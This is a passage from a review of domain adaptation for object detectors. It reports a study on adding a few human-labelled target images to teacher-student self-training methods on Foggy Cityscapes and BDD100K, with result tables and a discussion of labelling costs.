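If people are going to label some target images anyway, the simplest use for the labels is to train the detector on them. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, compared this with cleverer uses. They started from four source-free methods, all of which use a teacher and a student:

- **PETS** periodically swaps the roles of teacher and student.
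- **LPU** trains the student on low-confidence detections with soft targets.
- **LPLD** also learns from low-confidence detections, after removing the background score.
- **DDT** is Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher, which updates some of the teacher's weights faster than others.

They chose 5% of the target training images at random, gave the methods the true labels for those, and added the ordinary detection loss to whatever the method already did:

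L = L_self-training + (1/n) Σᵢ L_det(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n human-labelled images in a batch. Nothing else changed. The detector was DINO, a transformer of the DETR family that is unrelated to DINOv2 despite the name.

On Foggy Cityscapes, the source-only detector scored 32.6 and the oracle 62.5. On daytime BDD100K, they scored 26.2 and 58.0. The table gives AP50 and, in brackets, the share of the gap between the source-only and oracle scores that was recovered.

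| Method | Fog, no labels | Fog, 5% labelled | BDD100K, no labels | BDD100K, 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 46.5 (47%) | 52.9 (68%) | 36.2 (31%) | 40.5 (45%) |
| LPU | 48.7 (54%) | 53.4 (70%) | 21.1 (−16%) | 39.4 (41%) |
| LPLD | 47.0 (48%) | 55.3 (76%) | 28.5 (7%) | 38.1 (37%) |
| DDT | 53.7 (70%) | 58.7 (87%) | 34.8 (27%) | 48.4 (70%) |

The labels helped every method on both targets. In fog, the weakest method with labels came within a point of the strongest method without them. On BDD100K, all four methods with labels beat every method without them.

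Self-training alone did much worse on BDD100K than in fog, although the total gap is about the same size. DDT recovered 70% of the gap in synthetic fog and 27% on real streets in another country. LPU made the detector 5 points worse than it was without adaptation. Even a small labelled test set would probably have been enough to detect this drop.

The gains in the BDD100K column are larger partly because they involved much more human work. Five percent of the daytime BDD100K images is about 1,836 images, while 5% of the foggy images is about 149.

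For DDT in fog, Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of labels. The score was 55.4 with 1% of the images labelled (about 30) and 59.9 with 10%, which correspond to 76% and 91% of the gap. The gain from 30 images was 1.7 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs, so it is less certain than the rest.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much human labels add to self-training, but they never trained a detector on the labels alone, so their results don't show how much self-training would improve on that. In the weed study, Prabhakar and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled tiles alone and averaged the results over five random choices of tiles. On soybean, fine-tuning the cotton detector on five labelled tiles improved it more than self-training did, and took 1,500 training steps rather than 10,000.

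### Ten ways to steer self-training

Human labels might also improve the pseudo-labels on the other images. They show where the teacher is right and wrong, so they could reveal which classes it overlooks or how far to trust its scores. Zhang and colleagues tried ten ways of using this information, each added to ordinary training on the same labels.

Three of these methods change which pseudo-labels the student receives. One compares how common each class is in the human labels and in the teacher's labels for the same images, then adjusts the class's threshold. If buses make up 4% of the true objects but 2% of the pseudo-labels, the threshold for buses drops by about 0.05. Another measures the teacher's precision at several thresholds and picks the one that keeps the most correct boxes with a precision of at least 75%. The third lowers all the scores for a class whose labels have proved unreliable.

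Four others try to recover missed objects. The human labels show which of the boxes the teacher rejected were real objects. A small classifier learns to recognise such boxes, then searches for them among the rejected boxes in the unlabelled images. Two of the four methods give the student these boxes as full labels, and the other two only train it to raise its score for the presence of some object there. One method in each pair also checks whether the box reappears when the image is mirrored.

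The remaining three leave the labels alone and change how the student or teacher learns from them. One keeps the human-label loss and the self-training loss at similar sizes. One speeds up the teacher weights that matter most for the human labels. The other removes any part of a pseudo-label update that contradicts the human labels. If g_h is the direction in which the human labels push the weights and g_p is the direction from the pseudo-labels, then whenever the two conflict (g_p · g_h < 0), training uses

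g_p − (g_p · g_h / ‖g_h‖²) g_h

instead of g_p. With g_h = (1, 0) and g_p = (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2). The opposing part disappears and the rest remains.

The table shows how each changed AP50 in fog, compared with simply training on the 5% of labels.

| Additional use of the human labels | PETS | LPU | LPLD | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from class frequencies | +0.6 | +1.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
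| Thresholds from measured precision | +3.7 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Lower scores for unreliable classes | +2.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Recovered boxes as full labels | +3.1 | −5.2 | −6.9 | −5.0 |
| The same, with mirrored images | −2.3 | −6.9 | −7.1 | −5.3 |
| Recovered boxes raise the object score only | +1.6 | +0.9 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| The same, with mirrored images | +1.8 | +2.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
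| Balancing the two losses | +2.2 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Removing contradictory updates | +2.1 | +1.8 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Faster updates for selected teacher weights | +1.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

None of the ten improved DDT, the strongest method, by more than half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. The best choice differed for each method and changed again on BDD100K. A user would need more labels to find out which to pick.

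Adding recovered boxes as full labels did the most harm, even though missed objects are the main fault of pseudo-labels in fog. With DDT, it lowered AP50 for trains from 49.4 to 20.4. On BDD100K, the same approach slightly improved three of the four methods, but the mirrored version lowered PETS's score by 13.6 points. Recovering missed objects is risky when the recovered boxes are given a definite class and position, because either may be wrong.

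The small number of labels probably explains much of the inconsistency. Trains are rare in Cityscapes, so 149 images contain few of them, and the precision rule could change a class's threshold based on only two boxes. Ordinary training depends less on each label because it does not use the labels to estimate anything about the teacher.

Plain training can fairly be called "hard to beat" for most of the ten additional methods, but the gentler recovery method with mirrored images did a little better than that suggests. It beat plain training in ten of the 12 combinations of method, detector and target, and its average gain over all 12 was 0.7 points. The additional methods also seem more useful when labels are very scarce. With DDT and 30 labelled images, all except the two that add full boxes improved the score, by 1.2 points on average. Their average gain fell to 0.2 points with 149 images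 and was close to zero with about 300.

### When people cannot label the images

One objection is that adaptation without labels exists for users who can't get any. This objection can be strong when laws or contracts prevent annotators from viewing the footage, or when only specialists can interpret the data, as with X-rays or sonar recordings. A company with 1,000 cameras may also need separate labels for each one and new labels whenever the seasons change.

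In many other cases, labelling takes modest effort. Cordts and colleagues counted about 19 people and vehicles per Cityscapes image, so labelling 149 foggy images means drawing roughly 2,800 boxes, and 30 images means fewer than 600. Most of the experiments on adaptation without labels used far more labelled target images than that to choose settings and checkpoints. Someone who can label 149 images has to decide how many to train on and how many to keep for testing. There is good reason to keep some when the method sometimes makes the detector worse.

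Human labels also convey the target dataset's own labeling rules, for example that a person on a bicycle is a "rider", or which of four classes a pig belongs to. A general-purpose model may find the object without having learned the rule.

However, labels do not always improve a model. Plain updating on human labels made Jeon and colleagues' camera-trap model worse, and a few labelled tiles barely improved the soybean weed detector's performance on cotton.

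Zhang and colleagues' evidence is also narrow, covering only driving scenes with one artificial shift and one real one. They repeated the fog test with DETA, another transformer detector, and the labels again helped all four methods, by 2.5 to 10.4 points, but they did not test Faster R-CNN or YOLO. They picked the images to label at random. Choosing images in which the detector seems to miss objects might achieve more with the same number of labels. They also did not compare the 5% of human labels with labels from a tuned general-purpose model. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of labels work well together, since the same few human labels can both train the detector and tune the model that labels everything else.
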